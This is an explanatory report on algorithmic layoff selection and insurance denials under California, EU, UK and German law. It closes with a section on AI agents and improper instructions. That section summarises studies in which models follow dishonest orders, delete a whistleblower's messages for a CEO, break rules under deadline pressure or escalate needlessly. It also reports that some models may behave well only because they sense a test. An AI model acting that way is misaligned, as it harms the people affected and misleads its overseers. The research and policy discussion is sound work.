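The surveys that do ask about layoffs come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Capterra, which reviews business software, published one in January 2023. Resume Builder, which helps people write résumés, commissioned *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, apparently the survey that SB 947's supporters cited. ResumeTemplates.com, which also helps people write résumés, commissioned *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026).

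| Survey | Who answered | What they said about layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Capterra, January 2023 | 300 human resources leaders | 98% would rely on software and algorithms to cut costs in a recession |
| Resume Builder, June 2025 | 1,342 US managers | 66% of those who use AI to manage staff use it for layoffs |
| ResumeTemplates.com, July 2026 | 1,000 US managers at companies with more than 500 employees, all already using AI for decisions about their staff | 59% use it to help decide layoffs; 43% have let it decide one without human review |

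Capterra's 98 percent figure is less dramatic when read with another result from the same survey. According to Business Wire, only 35 percent of the leaders expected to rely mostly or solely on data when recommending how to reduce labor costs, and 20 percent expected to rely mostly or solely on gut instinct.

Resume Builder's 66 percent counts only managers who use AI for decisions about staff. Among all managers surveyed, the share is about 40 percent. Axios, reporting on *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025), pointed out that the data don't show whether these managers use AI to organize performance notes or ask ChatGPT whom to lay off.

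The 2026 figures are harder to believe. If all the managers who have let AI decide a layoff alone are among the 59 percent who use it for layoffs, nearly three-quarters of that group have done so. But executives and lawyers usually approve a large company's layoff list, so some managers may have meant that AI chose the people they proposed. Among managers who use AI for layoffs, 31 percent have it weigh sick days or medical leave and 14 percent have it weigh age, which is worrying even if the figures are only roughly right. An employer could easily break the law by counting a cancer patient's sick days or medical leave.

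### The few cases on record

Employers rarely say publicly how they chose which workers to lay off. Marketplace's *Algorithms may start deciding who gets fired* reported speculation that some US companies cutting staff around the start of 2023 had used algorithms, but none had disclosed doing so.

Two cases from abroad are better documented. In 2021 Xsolla, which processes payments for video games, dismissed about 150 people after its analysts measured their activity in email, chat and work-tracking software. The chief executive gave them this reason in a letter that soon became public. A person who solves problems by walking over to a colleague's desk would look idle in this data. In Britain, three make-up artists at a company in the Estée Lauder group lost their jobs in 2020 after a redundancy exercise that included a video interview scored by software. They brought a legal challenge and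 the company settled, so no court ruled on the scoring.

With so few cases, we can't tell whether the practice is rare or employers keep quiet about it. A company has little reason to announce that software chose whom to dismiss, and a dismissed worker may never suspect it.

### Three days to review 400 names

Suppose our manufacturer gives one senior manager three eight-hour days to check the software's list. She has 1,440 minutes for 400 names, or 3.6 minutes each. That is far longer than Cigna's doctors spent on a claim. She could read a one-page summary for each worker, but she wouldn't have time to phone a supervisor about every person whose ratings suddenly dropped.

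If she decides that 30 of the 400 don't belong on the list and the savings target stays the same, the people ranked 401st to 430th replace them. She hasn't reviewed those people's files. If the same share of them are mistakes, she will remove two or three more and will have examined about 432 people in all.

Reading only the files of people on the list has a more serious flaw, which is that it misses errors in the scores of people who are staying. Suppose the software credits 30 employees with training they never completed, which lifts them out of the lowest 400. They keep their jobs, and 30 people with correct scores are laid off instead. The manager could spend a week on the file of each person wrongly laid off without finding anything wrong in it. To catch the error, she would also have to check the files of people who are staying, and with 5,000 files to read in three days, she has 17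 seconds for each.

The company could divide the work among department managers. If 50 managers check eight names each, every name gets three hours of review from someone who probably knows the person. But each manager sees only her own team, and she may protect her staff at the expense of workers she has never met. She may also finish her review before a reversal in another department adds one of her people to the list.

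Software could help reviewers decide which cases to examine most closely. Human resources could run the ranking with several reasonable sets of weights. If 340 people are among the lowest 400 every time and another 120 move in and out, the choice among those 120 depends heavily on which weights someone prefers. In three days, a reviewer could spend 12 minutes on each of them. The other 340 could still include people with faulty data, so the company should let all employees check their records before it ranks anyone.

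Even a thorough review costs little compared with what is at stake. Fifteen minutes for each of 400 people comes to 100 hours.

### What California will require from July 2027

California's SB 947 became law the year after Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) calls it the first such law in the country. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), covers public and private employers from July 1, 2027. It applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation. It excludes calculators and databases, so an employer might argue that the act doesn't cover a spreadsheet that only adds up managers' ratings.

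An employer may not rely solely on such software to discipline or terminate an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the software, a person must corroborate the decision. The act doesn't define "primarily". When software ranks 5,000 people and managers change a dozen names, the employer has surely relied primarily on the software. It is much less clear whether it has done so when the software's score makes up 40 percent of a ranking and managers' ratings make up the rest.

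The person may corroborate the score using the same data that produced it, although the word "corroborate" suggests independent support. A committee analysis from the California Legislature describes an earlier version that required a human reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation" and compile evidence. In the earlier example, the ranking model mixed up two machinists' attendance records. If the mix-up is in the personnel database, a reviewer who checks the score against that database will find the same absences and wrongly confirm the score. A call to the supervisor would quickly expose the mistake, but the act only allows this and doesn't require it. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that a reviewer will need to go through evaluations, personnel files and witness interviews. That is good advice, but the act only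 says that supporting information may include them.

Accusations are also easier to corroborate than rankings. A reviewer can confirm that a machinist missed 12 shifts, but probably couldn't use his personnel file to confirm that he should rank 380th rather than 410th, because his rank depends on everyone else's files.

If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer may still dismiss the same person for another lawful reason.

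An employer that relied primarily on software must give the worker a separate written notice when it tells her the decision. The notice says that software was the main basis, that a person corroborated the result, and whom she can contact. It doesn't have to include her score, her rank or the weights. She may also ask for "a meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the software used, but the act sets no deadline for providing it. An earlier version would have entitled her to a copy of the last 12 months of that data. Because the description covers only her own data, she can't learn from it that 30 colleagues received credit for training they never did.

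Independent contractors get none of this. National Law Review (2026) notes that the vetoed bill would have covered them.

### Whether "termination" includes a layoff

SB 947 does not define "termination" or "layoff". In ordinary usage, a layoff is a termination of employment, and the act does not limit terminations to dismissals for misconduct or poor work.

An employer could argue that "termination" in SB 947 does not include layoffs. The act's main duties mention termination alongside discipline, and witness interviews suit an accusation against one person better than a workforce reduction. The employer might also cite California's layoff-notice law, Cal/WARN, which defines a layoff as a separation for lack of funds or work and a termination as the closure of an establishment's operations. But those definitions apply only to the chapter that contains them. Using them in SB 947 would also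 make no sense, because an employee has little use for a description of her own data if her employer closed the whole factory.

SB 947 probably covers the selection of workers for layoff. The legislature could have settled the question with one sentence but didn't, and no court has tested this reading because the act hasn't taken effect.

The bill may also leave unclear who has the burden of proof in a layoff. Once someone has shown that an employer used software for a decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. This would help workers a great deal, because they can't see how the employer chose whom to lay off. However, the clause that triggers the duty refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision". Deactivation means blocking a worker's account on an app, and the word is left over from before legislators narrowed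 the bill and removed it from the main duties. An employer could argue that this wording doesn't cover layoffs, so the burden never shifts. The rest of the bill's sentence mentions termination, so a court may well reject the argument, but a laid-off worker might have to wait for that ruling.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 400 workers, the manufacturer would owe $200,000. If each job costs $80,000 a year, the layoff saves $32 million a year, so the penalty would equal about two days of savings. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek court orders, punitive damages and legal fees, which could worry an employer more. Earlier versions of the bill would have let workers themselves sue for damages, but the enacted act has no such provision.

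### Layoffs that automation causes

California's SB 951, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, addresses why jobs are cut, not how an employer chooses which workers to lay off. It applies when AI or other automation replaces jobs and is a substantial cause of a layoff large enough to require a Cal/WARN notice. According to the enacted text at CalMatters, the employer must then state how many jobs it is cutting for that reason, in which occupations and places, which of the workers' tasks it will automate, and what type of technology it will use. The state will publish summaries.

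The two acts can apply separately or together:

| Why the jobs go | How the employer picks people | SB 947 | SB 951's extra disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost customer | Software ranks the staff | Probably applies | Not required |
| Chatbot replaces a call center | Everyone there goes | Little to apply to | Required |
| AI replaces half a department | Software ranks the department | Probably applies | Required |
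| Lost customer | Managers choose without software | Doesn't apply | Not required |

SB 951's notice will be useful mainly to researchers and officials who want to know how many jobs automation has replaced. It doesn't help a worker show that the employer picked the wrong person. Early versions of the bill would also have given workers at companies with more than 100 workers a right of first bid on the employer's other positions, but legislators dropped that right.

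### Europe's test of human involvement

European workers have had some protection against automated dismissal since 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, for instance when the automation is necessary for a contract, but the company must then generally let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The right isn't limited to employees, so drivers for ride-hailing apps could use it.

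Several drivers went to court in Amsterdam after Uber accused them of fraud and closed their accounts. Uber replied that staff on a risk team in Kraków had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defense because it found that the reviews were "only a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). One reason was that the court had seen no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account for good, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case.

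A judge could apply that test to our manufacturer by asking how often the manager with 3.6 minutes per name took someone off the list, and whether she ever spoke to a supervisor first. If she approved all 400, her review would look symbolic. She might have found no mistakes, but the company would need records of her work to show it.

The court also held that Uber couldn't rely on trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions. Uber had wrongly refused such information to three of the four drivers, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. On the same day, the court ruled on requests from drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the Ola case says the drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an earning profile, and how the company allocated journeys, among other things. The court largely sided with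 them. A score that affects how much work someone gets can therefore matter in law even if it is never used to end her contract.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a bank then refused to lend to her. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract.

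Suppose the manufacturer buys its rankings from a software vendor and dismisses nearly everyone in the lowest 400. Under SCHUFA, a worker could argue that the vendor's ranking was the decision, even though a manager signed it. That argument is less direct when the employer runs the model itself, because SCHUFA involved two separate companies. The worker would then rely on the Uber test and argue that the manager's role was symbolic. SB 947, by contrast, allows software to be the main basis for a dismissal and requires only corroboration.

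The EU's AI Act classes AI intended for decisions about ending employment as high-risk. Employers who use such a system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it. A person who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027, five months after SB 947 takes effect.

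The AI Act's definition depends on a system's intended use, which makes it awkward to apply to ChatGPT. Resume Builder found that 53 percent of managers who use AI at work rely most on ChatGPT, but OpenAI doesn't market it as a tool for choosing whom to dismiss. An employer that adopts it for that purpose may take on the heavier duties that the act otherwise places on the developer. A manager who pastes her team's reviews into a chatbot on her own probably doesn't know this rule exists.

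### Where workers can contest the selection

Rules about software help most where the law already lets workers challenge a selection. Most US workers are employed "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them without a reason, so they can challenge a selection only on grounds such as discrimination. Some union contracts may require layoffs by seniority, but without such protection, a worker who proves that the software ranked her wrongly may still have no remedy.

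Under a federal rule, an employer that asks workers aged 40 or over to give up age discrimination claims in a group layoff must give them a list of the job titles and ages of the people it selected and those it kept in the same unit. It must also give them 45 days to consider the offer. Workers can use the list to check whether everyone over 55 is leaving, but it doesn't show how anyone scored.

In Britain, employees with enough service, currently two years, can claim unfair dismissal if their employer selected them unfairly for redundancy. Tribunals look for reasonably objective criteria, fair scoring, and consultation with the people at risk. An employer planning 100 or more redundancies at one establishment must begin consulting representatives at least 45 days before the first dismissal. If a model scores the employees, a manager who can't explain a score would have trouble consulting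 the employee about it.

British workers still have difficulty seeing how their scores compare with those of colleagues who were kept. In *British Aerospace v Green* (1995), the company had selected more than 500 people for layoff from a workforce of about 7,000, and the dismissed workers asked for the assessments of those who kept their jobs. The Court of Appeal refused because it was reluctant to have tribunals re-mark thousands of assessments when the system looked fair and showed no obvious sign of abuse. That reluctance is understandable when managers have filled in paper forms. The practical objection is weaker if software produced all the scores, because an independent expert could rerun the ranking and report on errors without showing anyone a colleague's file.

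German law gives employers less freedom to choose the criteria. Under the Protection Against Dismissal Act, an employer choosing among workers who could do each other's jobs must consider length of service, age, dependents and severe disability. Many employers use a points table for this process, called social selection. For example, a table might give one point per year of age, one per year of service and four per child. A 50-year-old with 20 years' service and two children would then have 78 points, and a childless 30-year-old with five years' service would have 35. The employer would dismiss the 30-year-old first.

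Software can apply such a table safely, because a worker can add up her own points and the employer must explain the selection if she asks. But the table doesn't reward good work, and it can disadvantage younger workers. An employer may exempt people whose skills it particularly needs, and a performance model could influence that choice. The works council, which the staff elect, must have a chance to comment before each dismissal.

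German courts have also faced the problem of a fixed number of places. If an employer had wrongly kept one person, they used to let every dismissed worker with more points than that person rely on the mistake, so one error could undo many dismissals. In 2006 the Federal Labor Court abandoned this rule for points systems. A worker now loses if she would have been on the layoff list even with the scores corrected. This is fair to employers, but a worker now needs to know both that someone made a mistake and where she would have ranked without it.

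### What correction can mean once the job is gone

UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that in April 2021 a Dutch court ordered Uber to take back drivers whom its systems had linked to fraud. That is about the best remedy the drivers could hope for, but Uber hadn't defended the case, so the order is weak evidence of how a contested claim would end. Reinstatement was also unusually easy, because Uber could reactivate an account without taking work from any particular driver, whereas a factory may have no vacancy left.

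In Germany an unlawful dismissal is invalid, so the job legally continues and the employer may owe back pay, though many workers accept a settlement and leave. British tribunals can order reinstatement but usually award money instead, reduced by the chance that the worker would have lost her job anyway. If she would still have had a 30 percent chance of selection under a fair ranking, a £20,000 award for lost earnings falls to £14,000. In California, the law firm CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement among the remedies under SB 947. The enacted text doesn't use the word, but the enforcement procedures it borrows from other parts of the Labor Code may allow reinstatement.

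If the mistake was in the software, correcting it for one worker isn't enough. Suppose the manufacturer discovers that its model misread attendance data, reruns the ranking, and finds that 35 people on the layoff list should have stayed. Another 35 should have been on the list instead, but the manufacturer has already told them that their jobs are safe. It can dismiss the second group after all, compensate the first group for losing their jobs, or employ all 70 and miss its target.

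The best time to find this out is before anyone leaves. Cal/WARN's 60 days of notice would be long enough for workers to see their data and appeal to someone who can examine the whole ranking. The manufacturer could also budget for 20 successful appeals, which would cost at most 5 percent of the planned savings. A reviewer could then take up to 20 names off the list without having to replace them.

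## Would AI systems refuse what staff would refuse?

Suppose a company's layoff criteria count sick days taken for cancer treatment against an employee. A human resources officer who sees this can refuse to send the layoff notices, or report the company to a government agency. If a language-model agent ranks the staff and sends the notices, there may be nobody to object unless the agent does.

The argument that automation weakens this safeguard runs as follows:

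1. Staff sometimes stop improper instructions by refusing to carry them out or by reporting them.
2. AI systems carry out improper instructions more readily than staff do.
3. No other safeguard fills the gap.
4. Therefore, organizations that replace staff with AI will carry out more improper instructions.

An instruction is improper if it breaks the law or the organization's own rules. Telling staff to end every nursing-home stay on the day an algorithm predicted is improper, because Medicare requires plans to consider each patient individually. An order to cut 400 jobs may be harsh, but it is usually lawful, and an AI system that blocked it would be overruling the board on a business decision.

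### What employees stopped and what they revealed

Most of what the public knows about pressure on staff at naviHealth, which used nH Predict to forecast nursing-home stays, came from employees. STAT's series began with a tip from an employee at a small nursing home, according to *Denied by AI*, the Goldsmith journalism prize's summary of the reporting. The reporters relied on internal sources, confidential documents and court records. Insiders also demonstrated the algorithm for them on real patients, with the names hidden, according to the Online Journalism Awards. ProPublica's account of PxDx, Cigna's list for refusing claims in bulk, also depended on insiders.

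Employees had much less success in stopping these practices. STAT (2023) reported that naviHealth staff complained internally in 2021 that senior people were overruling attempts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Some of the patients needed daily infusions to treat infections. UnitedHealth also had rules that kept some patients, including people with cognitive impairments, from entering rehabilitation at all. In early November 2023, managers told reviewers to stop following those rules, according to STAT (2023). By then, journalists had published several critical stories and Medicare was preparing to audit denials. Outside pressure is a plausible explanation for the change, though the timing can't prove it.

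Cigna's PxDx system ran for more than a decade before reporters described it. A former executive who helped conceive it told ProPublica that some executives questioned whether such fast denials were legal, but that the legal department approved the idea. Cigna's doctors kept signing the denials. Two former Cigna doctors thought the system was unfair to patients, but they wouldn't let the reporters name them because they feared breaking confidentiality agreements.

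Doctors at naviHealth also went along with the software at least some of the time. In 2019, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day forecast when asserting that the patient no longer qualified for coverage, according to records that Ross and Herman obtained for STAT. That was before UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth, so it doesn't show what naviHealth's doctors do now.

*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes how Debby Day, who had been a medical director at Cigna for nearly 15 years, resisted when her managers told her to work faster. The company's monthly spreadsheet listed four minutes for a prior authorization request. Day took longer because she kept finding errors in the files. In one, a nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of a patient's neck, but the injury was to the hip. Day said that some colleagues kept up by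 pasting in the nurse's denial wording and moving on, which staff called "click and close".

The reporters worked out a formula that reproduced most doctors' productivity scores. It multiplies the number of cases by the minutes allotted to each, then divides by the time worked. A doctor who spent eight minutes each on requests allotted four would score 50 percent. Cigna gave Day an improvement plan that required at least 70 percent, which would allow her 5 minutes and 43 seconds for a four-minute request. She refused to change her approach, complained to human resources without success, and retired in 2022. Cigna called her a "disgruntled former employee" and said it doesn't let doctors rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation.

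Day's refusal probably helped the patients whose files reached her, but it did nothing for those whose files went to faster colleagues. More than 70 doctors received the same spreadsheet.

Some laws protect employees who report wrongdoing or refuse to take part in it. The US False Claims Act lets someone who knows of fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, and it forbids employers from retaliating. California forbids employers from punishing workers who refuse to take part in illegal activity. But a four-minute allotment may be legal, and a doctor who objects to it would then have much less protection.

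The first premise is therefore true, but staff seem to have helped more by reporting what they saw than by refusing to take part. An insurer that replaces its reviewers with AI may lose fewer staff refusals than expected, but it also loses most of the people who could tell a reporter or regulator what it is doing.

### Dishonest instructions to people and to models

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of people and AI. It uses two tasks in which participants can earn more by lying. In the die-roll task, they see the result of a die roll in private and report it, earning from one cent for reporting a one to six cents for reporting a six. In the tax task, they earn money by sorting numbers and then declare their income, and 35 percent of what they declare goes to the Red Cross.

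For the die-roll task, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else to report on their behalf. The agents were GPT-4 and another 975 people, who were offered a bonus for following the instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied 42 percent of the time and GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's research summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In the tax task, people complied 26 percent of the time and GPT-4 61 percent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of the fully dishonest die-roll requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent.

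The researchers also tested three prohibitions: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting the die is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each one either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's request. The outright ban at the end of the request worked best in both tasks. In the tax task, the statement about dishonesty made no clear difference when placed in the background instructions.

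An insurer could apply this by attaching a ban to every request, such as "Do not end a stay because it has passed the predicted length." But someone would have to foresee each kind of abuse, and a manager who wanted the agent to misbehave could leave the ban out.

These percentages are a poor guide to what would happen in an insurer's office today. Developers have since replaced all four models. The human agents risked only a small bonus by refusing, whereas an insurer's doctor may risk her job, so the gap between people and AI is probably narrower at work. Reporting a six after rolling a two is also an obvious lie, but an agent asked to deny therapy may have no way to tell that the denial is improper.

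The same experiments point to a problem that better refusals wouldn't solve. About 95 percent of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls, about 75 percent when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, and about 15 percent when they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A manager who would never write "stop this woman's therapy early" might be willing to tell a system to reduce the average stay. The 1 percent target that naviHealth allegedly set was a goal of this kind. It includes no instruction to deny anyone care, so an agent that refuses only explicit wrongdoing would accept it.

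### Newer models under corporate pressure

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, April 2026) tested 16 models on a much more serious request. Each model monitored staff messages at a fictional company, with the main goal of keeping the company profitable. The chief executive asked it to delete the messages of an employee who had found evidence of fraud and whom he appeared to have injured. Twelve models complied in at least half of their ten runs, and seven of them complied every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 never complied.

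The models refused more often than they raised the alarm. They tried to get help in only 16 of the 160 runs, and ten of those were runs of GPT-5.2. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 deleted the evidence every time, so a developer's models can improve a great deal on this test. But Rivasseau warns that the four models that always refused may have been trained on similar published scenarios, or may have behaved well because they recognized that they were being tested.

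Denying a claim or laying off staff is not like covering up an assault. A model that would cover up an assault seems unlikely to object to an aggressive savings target, but a model that would refuse to cover one up may still process an improper denial that looks like routine paperwork. In preliminary trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes deleted the messages when the evidence of injury was subtler, and the evidence that a denial is improper is usually even subtler than that.

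*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, August 2026) tested twelve models in a situation closer to ordinary office work. The models acted as purchasing assistants at a company subject to an environmental regulation. Suppliers with the required certificate charged at least $5,200 for an order of printer toner, while the cheapest supplier without one charged $2,800. The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified supplier.

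| Model | Rule worded as a command, no fine mentioned | Same wording, small and unlikely fine | Rule worded neutrally, small fine, urgent deadline | Same as previous column, plus an order to obey the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 9% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 0% | 40% |
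| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 0% | 8% |

Mentioning a small fine made Gemini much less likely to follow the rule, apparently because the fine turned an obligation into a cost the company could choose to pay. With neutral wording, a small fine and an urgent deadline, none of the 12 models chose a certified supplier in more than 9 percent of runs. Grok had chosen one in only 8 percent of runs with the same wording and fine but no deadline, so the deadline wasn't the only cause. However, GPT-OSS and Qwen had followed the neutrally worded rule at least 84 percent of the time without the deadline.

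This matters for insurance because Medicare Advantage plans must decide urgent requests within 72 hours, so an agent handling them would always be near a deadline. Five models also followed the rule in 4 percent of runs or fewer when company policy was to minimize costs, which resembles an insurer's savings target.

Buying the wrong toner doesn't visibly hurt anyone, though, and a model might be more careful with a sick patient's file. But "medically necessary" leaves much more room to rationalize a denial than a rule that a supplier must have a certificate. Companies can download and run ten of the 12 models themselves, and none of the 12 was its developer's most capable model at the time.

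The second premise therefore holds for many models in artificial settings, but some newer models refuse blatantly improper requests more reliably than the people in the die-roll experiment. None of these studies compares AI with insurance reviewers or human resources staff given the same improper instruction. An insurer could run that comparison using past cases, which would be far more informative than another die-roll experiment.

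### Replacing the employee who talks

The remaining premise is that no other safeguard replaces the one staff provide. Appeals correct individual denials, and random audits can show that too many were wrong, but neither necessarily reveals that a manager ordered the denials. People provided that information at naviHealth.

A leak becomes less likely when fewer people are involved. naviHealth reports having about 2,080 care coordinators and medical directors. If each of them had a 1 in 500 chance of reporting an improper target in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be over 98 percent. If AI did their work under 50 supervisors, the chance would fall to about 10 percent. The supervisors might have better evidence because they would see the instructions themselves, but the company could identify the source more easily.

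Written records could replace some of these witnesses. Few human reviewers write down that they are knowingly breaking a rule, but Okamoto and colleagues found that 96 percent of their models' violations came with an explanation that mentioned the regulation. An auditor could therefore find most of these violations by searching the logs for the regulation's name.

However, a company is unlikely to search its own logs for instructions that its executives gave. Reading explanations also works better for some models than others. Qwen was among the most compliant models, but it didn't mention the rule in 6.6 percent of its violations, compared with 1.6 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. A regulator would need the right to read the instructions and logs, and the company would have to store them where neither its managers nor its agents could delete them. The third premise might well be false with those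 arrangements, but it looks correct without them.

### One model, millions of cases

Supporters of automation can point out that human refusal is inconsistent. If an insurer gave an improper instruction to 500 reviewers and they complied as often as people did in the die-roll task, 290 would refuse and 210 would obey. The insurer could then send the refusers' cases to the other 210. A single well-trained model that refused would protect every patient. Managers couldn't pressure it with monthly scorecards or threats to its livelihood, and it would be as likely to refuse on the last case of the day as on the first. The developer could also test it on thousands of improper instructions before anyone used it.

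The reply is that when the same model handles every case, an instruction it accepts can be applied to all of them. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of the ways a manager might word an improper instruction. If she tries 20 wordings and the results are independent, the chance that at least one works is 64 percent. She can then use that wording for every patient. A doctor who heard 20 versions of the same improper request would become suspicious, but a model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of the earlier attempts.

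Using several models helps only if they fail in different ways. The models in Rivasseau's scenario did, so a second model from another developer might have refused what the first accepted. But in Okamoto and colleagues' study, all 12 models, from 11 developers, failed under deadline pressure. An insurer that divided its cases among those models would have gained little protection.

A shared flaw is at least easier to repair. Once somebody finds the wording that gets the model to comply, the developer can correct the model for all its users, whereas retraining 500 reviewers takes months and some will forget. The harm therefore depends on how quickly somebody finds the flaw. It would help to bar managers from changing an agent's instructions alone and to check automatically for sudden jumps in denials.

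The employer also chooses the model. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people pick an agent based on its past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Employers can select compliant staff too, by promoting those who meet the quota until someone like Day leaves, but this takes years, while switching to a more obedient model might take an afternoon. If regulators want to rely on AI refusals, they will have to test the model with the company's own instructions and require a new test whenever the model or the instructions change.

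### Refusing too much

A model that refused nearly everything would avoid carrying out improper instructions, but it would be useless. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tests whether models can tell proper instructions from improper ones. It uses 600 situations, mostly drawn from official reports on accidents and emergencies. Each has four versions, three of which add pressure such as urgency or a superior's authority. The model must comply with a request, refuse it, or escalate it to a higher authority.

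Eight models working alone chose the right response 59 percent of the time on average, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 73 percent. When the right response was to comply or refuse, the models escalated unnecessarily about 4 percent of the time. The researchers then had three specialist agents consider policy, hidden harm and the need for oversight before a fourth decided. Unnecessary escalation rose to 28 percent and accuracy fell to 55 percent, so adding more AI reviewers doesn't reliably improve judgement.

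These models were older and mostly small, and current ones would probably do better. The right response can also differ between fields. People may die if an emergency crew waits for permission, but an insurer can usually have a clinician review a doubtful denial while the patient's treatment continues.

When improper instructions are rare, even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them. Suppose an insurer's agents receive 100,000 instructions a year, of which 100 are improper. The agents flag 95 of the improper ones and 4 percent of the rest, which is 3,996 false alarms. At ten minutes each, a compliance officer could check all the alarms in about 680 hours, or a third of a working year. That expense is manageable, but the officer would find it hard to stay alert when about 98 percent of the alarms are false, so automation bias could return at the review stage.

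The harm from a mistaken refusal depends on what the agent refuses to do. If an agent wrongly declines to send a denial, the insurer may pay for treatment it didn't owe, but if it wrongly stops processing a request, the patient has to wait. Insurers should therefore let agents block denials but not approvals. Similarly, employers should let an agent hold back a dismissal notice, because a few days' delay harms the employer much less than a wrongful dismissal harms the worker.

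### Reporting the company

If an agent finds strong evidence of wrongdoing, it could decline and say why, alert someone inside the company, or contact the authorities. Researchers haven't settled which it should do. Rivasseau counts an attempt to reach law enforcement as ideal behavior, but notes that an earlier study by Apollo and OpenAI, which tested whether models would secretly report crimes, didn't specify whether they should.

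Internal reporting can fail because the complaint may end up with the people responsible. Day took hers to human resources and remained on the improvement plan. In Rivasseau's scenario, the agent answered to the chief executive who had apparently committed the crime. An agent that could only alert its own managers would not have helped in either case.

But letting agents report companies on their own initiative would cause serious problems. In the example above, a regulator would receive about 4,000 false reports a year from one insurer's agents, many of them containing patients' medical details. An agent sees only the documents it receives, so it could mistake a lawful policy for fraud or be misled by false evidence from a rival or disgruntled employee. A human whistleblower can ask a colleague what is going on, and the personal risk discourages her from reporting on a hunch. Companies would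 probably respond by giving their agents less information, which would make the agents' decisions about patients worse.

In most cases, it would be better for the agent to stop and alert a particular person whom the manager giving the instruction doesn't control. At an insurer, this could be a compliance officer who reports to the board. For a layoff, it could be an outside employment lawyer or, in Germany, the works council. The alert should go into a log that regulators can read, and the person alerted would decide whether to report the company. Immediate danger to someone's life is a reasonable exception, because help could come too late if the agent waits for that decision.

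The company can test this arrangement by planting improper instructions and checking whether the agent reports them and whether the officer acts on the report. The officer will also need better legal protection than reviewers have now, because she may be the only person left who can refuse.

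## Who can be held to account when an automated decision is wrong?

If nobody refuses an improper instruction and the appeal fails, the patient's last resort is a court. Supporters of existing law say a company is liable for a wrongful decision whatever tool it used. Patients have tested that claim in lawsuits against UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna, and courts have let at least part of each case proceed. But the claim looks weaker because a patient may recover far less than she lost through the denial.

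The main rulings came early in each case, and none of the judges decided whether the insurer had wronged anyone. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit generally assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy.

### Whom the baker could sue

The baker's insurer refused to cover 12 therapy sessions after its software left her nerve injury out of a summary and a nurse clicked "deny". Her options depend heavily on where her coverage comes from.

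| Defendant | What she would have to prove | What she could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer, if she bought the policy herself | The policy covered the sessions; for bad faith, the refusal was also unreasonable | The cost of the sessions; in many states, damages for the harm and sometimes a punitive sum |
| Insurer or administrator of an employer's plan | The plan's terms covered the sessions, and often that the refusal was unreasonable | The cost of the sessions, perhaps legal fees, or an order to change the practice |
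| Medicare Advantage insurer | The insurer broke a promise in its own coverage documents | Unsettled; perhaps part of her premiums |
| Software vendor | The vendor owed her a duty of care, and its faulty software caused the refusal | Damages in theory |
| Nurse or doctor who refused | The reviewer owed her a duty of care, though she was not the reviewer's patient | Usually nothing, though a licensing board may discipline the reviewer |

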